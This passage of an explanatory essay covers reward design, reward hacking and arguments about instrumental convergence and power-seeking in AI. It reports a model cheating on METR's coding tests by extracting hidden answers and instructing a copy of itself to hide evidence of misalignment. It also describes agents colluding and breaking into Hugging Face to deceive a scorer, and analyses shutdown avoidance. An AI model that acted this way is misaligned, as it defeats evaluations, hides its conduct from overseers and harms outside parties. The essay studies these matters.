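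Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result shows why Keeney wants a set of fundamental objectives to be complete, and why a manager with a single target also needs limits on side effects. It does not concern means mistaken for ends, since all four attributes in the recommendation example are ends. It also doesn't require the robot to find a loophole or anyone to measure the proxy badly.

### Driving rewards and coding tests

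Designers have also had to choose rewards for self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a collaboration between Bosch and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed reward functions from published research. The reviewers also asked the researchers who had published those functions about the details.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 1 point for each kilometre and subtracts 1,000 points for each crash. A car that crashes every 2,000 kilometres gains a net 1,000 points over that distance, so it scores higher than a car that stays parked. Few designers would accept that crash rate, but they could easily choose the two numbers without calculating this result. The function also rewards distance, which is usually only a means to arriving somewhere, so a car could earn more by taking a longer route.

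Reward hacking now affects attempts to measure what AI models can do. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR (2026) reported on its attempt to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

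| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

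Passing a test is normally evidence that a model can do the work, but not if the model got hold of the answer instead of working it out. Cheating in this way resembles moving the mayor's monitor to a park, and is an instance of Goodhart's law. Counting each attempt at cheating as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

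METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. It warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect this rate, so it may be different in ordinary use. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI did not use the score in these tests as the training reward, so the cheating doesn't show whether the model was pursuing reward, trying to pass the test or doing something else.

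### What a trained system pursues

An analyst can ask the commuter why she wants to avoid traffic jams, and can ask the bicycle agent's designers why they rewarded it for approaching the goal. The designers would presumably answer that they wanted it to arrive. Keeney's question thus works for the people who write a reward function, but it is much less reliable for the system they train. The bicycle agent cannot answer, and although a language model can, training has also shaped its answers. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

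A deeper problem with the comparison to Keeney is that a value model describes what a decision maker cares about, whereas a trained system may not care about its reward at all. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the patterns of thought and action that led to it, and that these patterns need not involve reward. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever helped the AI recognize the rubbish, pick it up and put it away.

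Turner sees no reason for the AI to seize the button if it later discovers what the button does, because thoughts about the button did not lead to its earlier rewards. If its final goal is to put rubbish away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it repeatedly would make the AI care about the button and neglect the rubbish.

Turner argues that selecting for systems that earn a lot of reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally make genetic fitness their goal. Selection for reward also favours systems that pursue anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal or one that seeks reward itself.

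Theorems also guarantee that some learning methods will find the best policy for their reward. Turner thinks these theorems do not apply to real systems, because their conditions require far too much exploration. A robot that tried every available action would soon destroy itself. A commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but doubted that they depart from pure optimization in the ways Turner describes, since training typically searches for policies that earn a lot of reward.

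Turner's argument is weaker for current language models. He limits it to certain common training methods, and says he has not yet analysed what happens when a system first learns from a large body of text. A language model will have encountered descriptions of reward before designers begin to reward it, so thoughts about reward could come before successful actions and be strengthened along with them. Turner accepts that reward can become a system's goal, but denies that this happens by default.

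He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This choice separates reward from task completion, which usually occur together, much as the test for a means objective separates a means from its end. The coding tests do not show whether a model is a reward optimizer, because a model that extracts a hidden answer passes the test whether its objective is reward or task completion.

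The results on shaping and omitted ends show which behaviour a reward function favours. If Turner is right, designers cannot infer a trained system's final goal directly from that function. An agent could learn to circle because training strengthened turning towards the goal, without any tendency to seek points in other situations. Turner notes that reward shaping is hard to reconcile with the view that rewards represent what designers ultimately want, because designers deliberately reward steps they value only as means.

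### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, Alice wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that took the function literally might drive straight into lava. Under *inverse reward design*, Rob instead infers which true preferences would have led Alice to write this function for the environment she had in mind.

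The method assumes that Alice is more likely to choose a proxy if it produces behaviour she likes in the training environment. In symbols, w̃ is the proxy she writes, w is a candidate for her true preferences, and U(w̃, w) is the expected value, judged by w, of the training behaviour that the proxy produces:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β × U(w̃, w)) / Σ exp(β × U(v, w))

The sum covers every proxy v she could have written, and β measures how good she is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into beliefs about her true preferences.

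Suppose Alice can write a proxy that penalizes grass or one that ignores it. If she dislikes grass, the resulting behaviour is worth 5 to her with the penalty and 3 without it. If she doesn't mind grass, the values are reversed, because avoiding it takes longer. With β equal to 1, she writes the penalty with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) = 0.88 if she dislikes grass, and 0.12 if she doesn't. If Rob initially considers both preferences equally likely and then sees the penalty, it should be 88% confident that she dislikes grass.

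Rob can infer far less from Alice leaving lava out of the proxy. The training environment has no lava, so a proxy that penalizes it and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Alice is equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of lava. Rob's beliefs about lava therefore don't change, but Rob has learned that it cannot rely on the proxy where there is lava.

Rob still has to choose a route. Suppose the direct route across lava takes 5 steps, a detour takes 9, and each step loses 1 point. Rob thinks it equally likely that crossing lava loses no extra points or 20 extra points. The direct route then loses 15 points on average, so Rob should take the detour. If Rob thought there was only a 10% chance that lava was harmful, the average loss would fall to 7 and Rob would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with cautious planning. A planner that prepared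 for the worst case would still take the detour at 10%, but it would also avoid a harmless new kind of paving.

"Inverse Reward Design" reports that, in simulated environments, robots using its method substantially outperformed robots that took the proxy literally. The method can also help with reward hacking. In one environment, two sensors always agree about the target during training but later disagree about certain squares. The literal robot goes to squares that only one sensor identifies as the target, while the robot that uses inverse reward design goes to squares that both identify as the target.

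The calculation is difficult because the formula sums over every proxy Alice could have written, and Rob must solve a planning problem for each. With ten possible weights on each of 20 features, there would be 10²⁰ proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, such as including only a sample of proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the same difficulty. There, the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, so she does not have to find a single function that works in all of them, and the robot infers one true reward from all the proxies.

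The robot also needs a set of possible true rewards and a starting probability for each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes this as its only assumption about the true rewards, but the assumption is demanding. If none of the possible rewards penalizes lava, no amount of calculation will make the robot avoid it.

Inverse reward design is also limited by its assumption that the proxy worked reasonably well in training. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward for the bicycle failed in the environment they wrote it for. A robot that applied inverse reward design to their function would treat the circling it produced as evidence that they wanted the bicycle to go in circles. The method helps most when a proxy works in training but fails in a new environment.

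Rob could also ask Alice about lava before crossing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention asking for help as one use of the robot's uncertainty. Rob would then learn her preferences from her, as an analyst does from a client, instead of guessing them, but only for the hazards Rob knows to ask about.

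## Instrumental subgoals in arguments about AI risk

Rob had a reason to ask Alice about lava because it was unsure what she wanted. The best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous instead concern an agent that has a definite final goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Such an agent adopts instrumental subgoals, which correspond to a person's means objectives. According to these arguments, some subgoals would be the same for almost any final goal, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*.

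Stephen Omohundro reached this idea from microeconomic theory in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he argued that any efficient goal-directed system would develop certain motives, whatever its main goal, without anybody programming them in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in 2012. It has four premises:

1. A capable AI agent will have final goals, and its intelligence won't ensure that people share them.
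2. Staying in operation, keeping the same final goals and acquiring resources help to achieve most final goals.
3. A capable agent will notice this and pursue those things.
4. Its pursuit of them will conflict with human interests.

A small means-ends network illustrates the second premise. Each cell describes an arrow from a means on the left to a final goal at the top.

| Means | Compute digits of π | Make paperclips | Deliver a quart of milk quickly |
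|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in operation | It can go on calculating | It can go on producing | Helps until the milk arrives |
| Keep the same final goal | Later versions still calculate | Later versions still make paperclips | Helps until the milk arrives |
| Acquire resources | More computers | More steel and factories | No help, and it causes a delay |
| Improve its own abilities | Faster methods | Better machines | No help, and it causes a delay |

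The first two columns show the convergence that worried Omohundro and Bostrom. The milk example comes from *Instrumental Divergence*, where Gallow points out that hoarding resources would be irrational for an agent with this goal, since it would only keep the agent's owner waiting.

### Whether an AI agent has final goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal, supports the first premise. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates this to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. A highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to compute digits of π would not conclude that this is a waste of time and take up art instead. If people want an agent to have good goals, they have to design it that way.

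Gallow questions whether an intelligent system must want anything. Software already does many tasks that people once did, such as playing chess, but we can say it has desires only in a loose sense. He also doubts that the orthogonality thesis makes an AI's goals unpredictable. Intelligence may be compatible with any goal, but a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have a random goal.

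*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly answers the first doubt. Language models are not very agentic by themselves, but companies can build them into systems that plan and act. Companies have a strong incentive to do so, because systems that carry out complex plans can replace human labour. Tarsney leaves the second doubt open. He models an agent's final goals as random to represent ignorance about them, and allows that real systems may predictably have goals that make them avoid power.

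### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Bostrom defines a convergent instrumental value as something that would make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. Gallow denies that this follows. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

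Suppose a billion dollars would be worth 100 to someone, she has one chance in a thousand of making it, and the years of effort would cost her 5. Trying is then worth

0.001 × 100 − 5 = −4.9

and she should not try, although she would love to have the money.

Defenders of Bostrom often reply that a superintelligent agent would face lower costs. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply makes an assumption about the agent's goals that the orthogonality thesis doesn't allow. His answer seems too strong. Part of the cost of getting a billion dollars is the chance of failing and the time taken from other projects, and a more capable agent would fail less often and finish sooner. If such an agent had a one in five chance of succeeding and the effort cost 2, trying would be worth 18.

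Agents may also have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same point to self-preservation, since staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. In Keeney's terms, a means can help with one fundamental objective and harm another, so an analyst has to follow every arrow that leads from it in the means-ends network.

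Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. Some accounts require the action to make the goal more likely to be achieved, and others require it to fit the goal in some way. Sharadin doubts that either kind supports the dangerous forms of convergence.

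### Counting the goals that favour survival

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a theorem. The most influential attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad presents in simplified form. An agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step. The power of a state s is

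Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can earn from s by acting optimally, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, since power concerns what it can do next. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

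Suppose the agent can move at once to any of k states and stay there. If M is the highest of their k rewards, then V*(s) = R(s) + γM/(1 − γ), and the formula reduces to

Power(s) = E[M]

The power of a state is the average reward of the best option it offers. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with k options has a power of k/(k + 1). An agent that has shut down can only stay in one state, so its power is 1/2, while an agent with three states open to it has a power of 3/4.

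Turner and colleagues counted permutations to avoid such a specific assumption about rewards. Suppose an agent must either shut down or go on to one of three other permanent states, and the four states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so a patient agent would avoid it in the other 18.

Under the general theorem, if one option offers everything another does once the states are relabelled, at least as many permutations favour the first option as favour the second. The theorem requires that the agent can't reach the states that either option leads to by choosing a third. An agent in a building with two rooms and an off switch would break this condition if it could leave a room and choose again.

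Turner and colleagues concluded from these results that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Turner had earlier been cautious about this line of work. In the post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he described one of his first results as "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable.

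Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking power from people. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save whales or help humanity would also seek power in this sense.

He also questions the counting, using an example in which the designers replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the alternative has three, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland in nine out of every twelve permutations. Most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning used to predict that they would resist shutdown.

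A defender could say that a sensible agent would care little about the differences between kinds of sheep-counting, whereas the states open to a working agent differ in ways that matter for many goals. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was meant to hold without such claims.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on permutations of them. An agent that gives its highest reward to shutting down would still pursue shutdown, even though most permutations of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown. The number of such permutations would matter if training could just as easily have produced one of the permuted versions, but the theorem doesn't show that.

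### What random final goals would favour

Gallow tests the premise on an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, whose final goals are random. This test may favour the premise more than real systems would. The value Sia places on each complete way the world could turn out is drawn independently from a symmetrical distribution, and all of these distributions have the same average. In a single choice between two options, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are.

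With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, provided the value of each outcome is drawn from the same normal distribution. The value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, and averages vary less than single numbers. A gamble with two equally likely results has √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, times the spread of a certain result. The certain option is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst. This bias doesn't clearly favour any item on Bostrom's list. Self-improvement, for example, could leave more to chance, because a cleverer version of Sia might do things that the present one cannot predict.

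Sia is also biased towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take the first of ten prizes, which ends the game, or wait and take any later prize as it comes up. If Sia's preferences are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten.

Gallow shows that this bias can differ from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can end a game by taking a safe option or play a round of Russian roulette, after which, if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the bias is towards playing, even though playing could kill Sia.

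Gallow finds better support for goal preservation. Sia can keep its goals and then choose between a and b, or adopt new goals that will make it choose a. The three possible results are keeping its goals and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the values of these results are independent draws from the same distribution, changing goals is best one time in three, so Sia keeps its goals with a probability of 2/3. There are exceptions, such as when Sia cannot pursue its goal without changing it. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes Sia want only to press the right one.

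Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but that most of Bostrom's list lacks support. However, none of Gallow's examples includes a resource that Sia could acquire now and use later for whatever it wanted. His even odds for a single choice don't settle the question, because a resource is useful for what an agent can do with it afterwards.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject even the case for goal preservation. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and that an agent doesn't break this requirement by abandoning a goal. For example, someone who stops wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational for no longer practising.

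A commenter in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that this is a dispute about words. The commenter argued that the agents we should fear are those that want something as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Such a person would refuse a drug that would make him want to kill, because he could foresee the deaths. The pianist, by contrast, did not choose to lose her ambition while she still had it.

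Southan and colleagues may be right about what rationality requires, but what an AI system will do depends on how it selects its actions. If it selects them by predicting how well they will serve its present goal, it will usually reject an action that would erase that goal. Otherwise, we could infer little about its behavior from a proof that preserving its goal is rational.

### When options can be ranked by power

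Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea that agents seek power. He defines an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. He considers a random agent that maximizes expected utility. He assumes that nobody has reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that it is not indifferent to everything.

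If one option offers all the lotteries that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Survival usually fits this description because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

Tarsney proves a stronger result for an option that widens the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to get it. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.6 where it is and 0.9 in the more powerful position, and failure has a utility of 0. It will try as long as

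(1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.6

where p is the probability of failure, so it accepts any risk below one in three.

Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, it is always worth having, but the same is true of free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary and that real choices rarely satisfy their conditions, since nearly every option rules out something that another allows. He therefore looks for a complete ranking of options by power that would predict what random agents tend to choose, but proves that no such ranking exists.

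His proof uses two options. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
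| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one wants to make that outcome less likely, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome wants to make it more likely. A ranking of options by how much power they give can therefore predict an agent's behaviour only if it takes some account of the agent's goals.

The difficulty largely disappears if an agent could bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to want that much power, unless its prospects are already very good or the downsides of trying are too great. Tarsney's result therefore predicts more about a system with a good chance of dominating the world than about one that must live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and closes off options such as a quiet life.

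### From wanting power to harming people

One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get whatever topping they asked for. In his sense, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer to one another, one person's power to get an outcome depends partly on others' inability to prevent it. Tarsney leaves for later work the question of when an agent that wants power will also try to take it from others.

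Thorstad focuses on how much power an agent would seek. Most people want money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. To show that AI could cause a catastrophe, critics of AI have to argue that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

The usual argument is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat. To be dangerous, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that it outweighed disempowerment.

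Stuart Russell describes an agent of this kind that is told to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible and gives tumours to every living person in order to test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, replying that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad takes this as evidence that systems with a good understanding of morality are less likely to follow a badly stated goal literally.

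The exchange is weak evidence because GPT-4o had no tumours to distribute and gained nothing by saying yes. An agent's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when an unethical step would help it finish a task.

The two sides also need different levels of confidence. Thorstad asks whether the arguments establish that agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, but notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

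### A misplaced end and a well-chosen means

Instrumental subgoals are easy to confuse with proxy objectives, because in both cases an AI system pursues something that people did not want for its own sake. Suppose a mayor's staff give an AI agent the job of lowering the reading on the city's pollution monitor, and the agent acquires a low reading as its final goal. It moves the monitor to a park, then hides the move because the staff would put the monitor back. The low reading is a proxy objective for cleaner air, while hiding the move is an instrumental subgoal that the agent pursues only to keep the reading low.

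| | Lowering the reading | Hiding the move |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Proxy objective | Instrumental subgoal |
| Where it comes from | The staff's instructions | The agent's own planning |
| Relation to an end | Stands in for people's health | Helps to keep the reading low |
| What went wrong | People put a sign of clean air where their end should be | The agent chose an effective means, but to an end people don't share |

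Hiding the move is important to the agent because it keeps the reading low. If we then ask why a low reading is important, the agent has no further reason, although the staff could give one. Keeney's questions would have helped the staff before they wrote the instructions, but they would not have helped the agent, because its network of means and ends contains no mistake.

Correcting the proxy would remove the agent's reason to move the monitor, but some other instrumental subgoals would remain. An agent whose final goal was to reduce illness would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not prevent illness once it was off. People might welcome this most of the time. They would object if the agent had a false belief about what makes people ill, or if its designers had left out other things people care about, such as their freedom to travel. Russell's cancer researcher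 has the second fault. People share its final goal, but it lacks their other ends, which would have ruled out the experiment.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that people should treat instrumental goals as structural features to manage, not as failures to eliminate. This is how organizations ordinarily treat human staff. The director of the clean-air agency expects the bus depot manager to protect her budget and keep her buses running, because the manager can't cut emissions without them. The director needs to set limits on how the manager does this.

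### When a means becomes an end

A means can also become an end. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *intrinsification* for cases where an agent first pursues something because it helps with a goal and later values it for its own sake. People seem to do this with money, and the students who worked longer for more points may have done it within minutes. An AI agent that had often needed more computing power to finish its tasks might come to value computing power even when it had no task.

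With intrinsification, an agent could acquire a means as a second final goal even if its designers rewarded only the true end. This differs from the problem that Marklund and colleagues analysed, in which the reward function itself gives credit for a means.

The closest evidence from AI systems is an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, which Thorstad describes. They trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

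The agent pursued a means without its end, but this does not show that it ever valued keys as a means. From the start, training may have reinforced approaching keys, as Turner's account of reward would predict. To tell which happened, researchers could save copies of the agent at several stages of training and test each one where there are keys but no chests. If intrinsification occurs, the early copies should stop collecting keys and the later ones should continue.

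Thorstad doubts that such results apply to language models. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would hoard keys, it answered that this would be counterproductive because the game gives points for opening chests. That shows the model can tell a means from an end when asked. But the students who worked for points could presumably also have explained what the points were for, so the answer doesn't show that the model would act on the distinction.

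Goal preservation would give an agent a reason to avoid intrinsification, because the new final goal would compete with the old ones. But the agent could avoid it only if it noticed the change and had some control over it, and a system in training may not have that control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that the empirical case for catastrophic difficulty in shutting down AI systems needs much more evidence. The most detailed recent evidence of instrumental behaviour comes from an accident rather than a designed test. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

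METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer worked. A month earlier, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had given the early explanation that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and had become confident that no honest solution existed. Breaking into Hugging Face was a means to learning what the scorer checked, which was a means to deceiving it, which was a means to a passing score.

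One arrow in this chain rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would examine how they had obtained their results. OpenAI had not implemented that check, and METR thinks the agents could have cheated successfully without learning anything more. Like the pipeline managers' claims about what prevents accidents, an agent's beliefs about its means can be false, and people may suffer the side effects even when the means achieves nothing.

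The incident supports the third premise of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, that capable agents will find and pursue means to their goals. It also weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o, because an agent can evidently understand a moral objection without acting on it. METR reports that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. The two findings don't contradict each other, since GPT-4o is a different and older model.

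The second premise, that agents with many different final goals would share the same means, gets little support because these agents all had much the same task. They also didn't behave as if bent on preserving their own prospects. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. METR's explanation is that they expected the group's research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. The records can't show whether helping was a final goal for them or a habit that had usually been rewarded in training.

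METR's account of the agents' motives also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to review them, and these were often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

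A commenter in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* found these terms much too restrictive and wanted neutral investigators with editorial independence. The discussion also quotes the reasoning of one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. It would be useful to know why that agent acted differently from the others in the same situation.

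According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Such investigations can show what agents did for the sake of a score. But to test convergence, researchers would have to give agents quite different final goals and the same opportunity to gain a resource, such as extra computing power, inside a sealed simulation. In half of the trials, the agents should know that the extra computing power is useless for their task. If agents with different goals seek it only when it is useful, they are treating it as a shared means. If they also seek it when it is useless, they may have come to value it for itself, or may be repeating what worked in training.
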